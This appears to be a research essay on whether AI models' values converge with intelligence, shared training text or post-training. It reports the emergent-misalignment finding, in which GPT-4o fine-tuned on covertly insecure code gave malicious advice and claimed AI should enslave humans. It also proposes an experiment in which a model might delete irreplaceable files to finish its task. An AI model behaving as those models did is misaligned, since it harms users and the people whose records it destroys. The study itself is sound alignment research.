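Any real similarity in models' values could have at least three causes. Intelligence might lead any mind to the same values, as the convergence claim requires. Models might absorb the same values from overlapping collections of human writing, as Mazeika and colleagues suspect, which is close to Heylighen's view. Or developers might instil similar values during post-training, when they train a model that has already learned to predict text to give helpful and harmless answers.

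| If models agree because of | Models without post-training | Models from different countries | Models trained on very different text |
|---|---|---|---|
| intelligence | The capable ones agree | They agree | They still agree |
| shared text | They agree | They agree as far as their text overlaps | They disagree |
| similar post-training | They disagree more than finished models do | They agree if developers reward the same behaviour | They agree if their post-training is the same |

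There is little evidence about models without post-training, because such models often continue a question instead of answering it. Mazeika and colleagues used chat models for most of their experiments, and Takemoto preferred post-trained models. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five post-training methods but doesn't score the models beforehand. Zhang and colleagues compared some models before and after post-training and found that it made each model's answers more concentrated and shifted them, but not always in the same direction. Qwen models' answers moved almost directly towards the human average, while those of earlier Llama models moved in a considerably different direction. This suggests that post-training produces at least some of the narrowness, but that companies don't all shift their models' answers in the same direction.

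Chinese and American models can have quite similar values. In Zhang and colleagues' results, two Chinese models, DeepSeek's chat model and Kimi K2, lie 0.920 and 0.945 from the human average, and the American model GPT-4o lies 0.952 from it. All three models rank stimulation first. The three explanations all predict this similarity, so it doesn't help distinguish between them. Chinese and American developers use much of the same text and similar methods, and some train their models on the answers of other companies' models.

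Differences in training text are more informative. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) studied ten reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured agency, which covers values such as achievement and independence, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured communion, which covers values such as love and friendship. The difference remained even when both were fine-tuned in the same way on the same preference data, and Christian traced it to the underlying models, which had only learned to predict text.

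*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes an experiment in which Tice and colleagues included text about well-behaved AI systems in a model's early training. This reduced the model's misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent, although post-training then weakened the effect.

These results favour text over intelligence as the explanation, because a model's training text can change its values without making it much more or less intelligent. Christian's result also suggests that overlapping text doesn't guarantee the same values, since Llama and Gemma must have been trained on many of the same web pages. A stronger test would be to train one model only on old Chinese books and another only on old English ones, then compare their values without any post-training. However, there may not be enough old books to make either model very capable.

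Zhang and colleagues credit post-training, but they also propose that larger models converge because they compress the text they train on. A model can store only about 3.64 bits per parameter, so in this theory it has to replace most individual facts with general rules, and it learns values as part of those rules. However, if two models train on the same text, the larger one can store more of it and should need to compress it less, so the theory doesn't explain why size alone would make models' values more similar.

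### Changing a model's values

Jan Betley and colleagues found it surprisingly easy to give a capable model bad values, which is evidence against the idea that intelligence produces good ones. For *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or AI. Yet the model then responded to a set of unrelated questions with things like malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans about a fifth of the time. In some models the share was as high as half. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

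The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this. A model behaved normally when it was trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model that misbehaved seems to have learned what sort of assistant would secretly harm its user, and then to have acted like that assistant in other situations.

Training GPT-4o on six thousand examples cannot have removed much of what it knew, so the original and retrained models had similar knowledge but very different values. GPT-4o mini, which is smaller and less capable, hardly changed, perhaps because it was worse at drawing a broad lesson from the examples.

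Training can also improve values without adding much capability. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to share the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens, while penalising changes in how it processed other text. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on questions it had not seen in training. Kutasov and colleagues improved the behaviour of older Claude models by training them to give ethical advice. They also got improvements from training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well.

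Such improvements can be fragile. *Helpfulness Hurts* reports that training a model to be helpful weakened the compassion for animals it had acquired earlier, while training it to write code did not. This is a reason for caution about the scope claim, because a developer could make a model kinder to its users and less concerned about other creatures at the same time.

The improvements may also fail to carry over to other contexts. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence leads models to good values. If it did, a capable model that developers had started in the right direction would work out the rest.

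A defender of convergence could reply that these models are still not intelligent enough, or have never had the chance to reflect on their values at length and revise them. The experiments can't rule out either possibility. But this reply supports the convergence claim better than the proportion claim, which predicts gradual improvement well before any such threshold.

### A test of preservation at a cost

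These studies hardly test the content claim, because a model gives up nothing when it chooses the survival of a species in a questionnaire. In one of Mazeika and colleagues' example questions, a model must choose between saving OpenAI's model weights (the parameters that make up a model) from permanent deletion and saving a child from a terminal illness, but it loses nothing itself by choosing the child.

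Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether models will preserve species, records or minds when doing so would set back a goal they are working toward. The closest study may be *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which gives models economic choice tasks that include environmental preferences.

Researchers could run such an experiment by asking a model to process a large set of weather data on a computer with too little storage, and scoring it by how much it finishes. The model could make room by deleting other files, one of which holds the only recordings of a dying language. The instructions would not mention preserving anything. By varying how much more data each deletion would let the model process, researchers could find how large that gain must be before the model deletes each file.

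Leaving work unfinished is a better sacrifice to ask of a model than giving up a reward, because Zhou and Ackerman found that promised outcomes did not affect how well models worked. The researchers could then change one detail at a time.

| Comparison | What a difference in price would reveal |
|---|---|
| The only copy of the recordings, or one of many | Whether the model cares that information would be lost |
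| Recordings, or random digits of the same length | Whether it protects meaning and structure or just data |
| Records that help with its task, or records that don't | Whether it protects them only because they are useful |
| The user's own records, or a stranger's | Whether the protection covers outsiders |
| A bird population in a simulation, or its stored genome | Whether it protects the bearer as well as the information |

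With ten kinds of item, five prices and 50 runs of each combination, this would take 2,500 runs per model. Researchers would test the proportion claim by comparing models of several sizes with the same post-training to see whether the larger ones paid more. They would test the convergence claim by comparing equally capable models with different training text and post-training to see whether they paid similar prices. They would also have to make the task look ordinary, since recent models often identify a task as a possible test.

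A model might treat a simulation as a game because no real birds are at stake. To test whether it protects species, researchers could instead give it a real budget for computing time and let it donate part of the money to a conservation project, which would leave less for its own work. To test whether it protects minds, they could make one of the files the only saved copy of an old language model. A model that kept this file and deleted the recordings of the dying language would be protecting information, but perhaps only that of its own kind.
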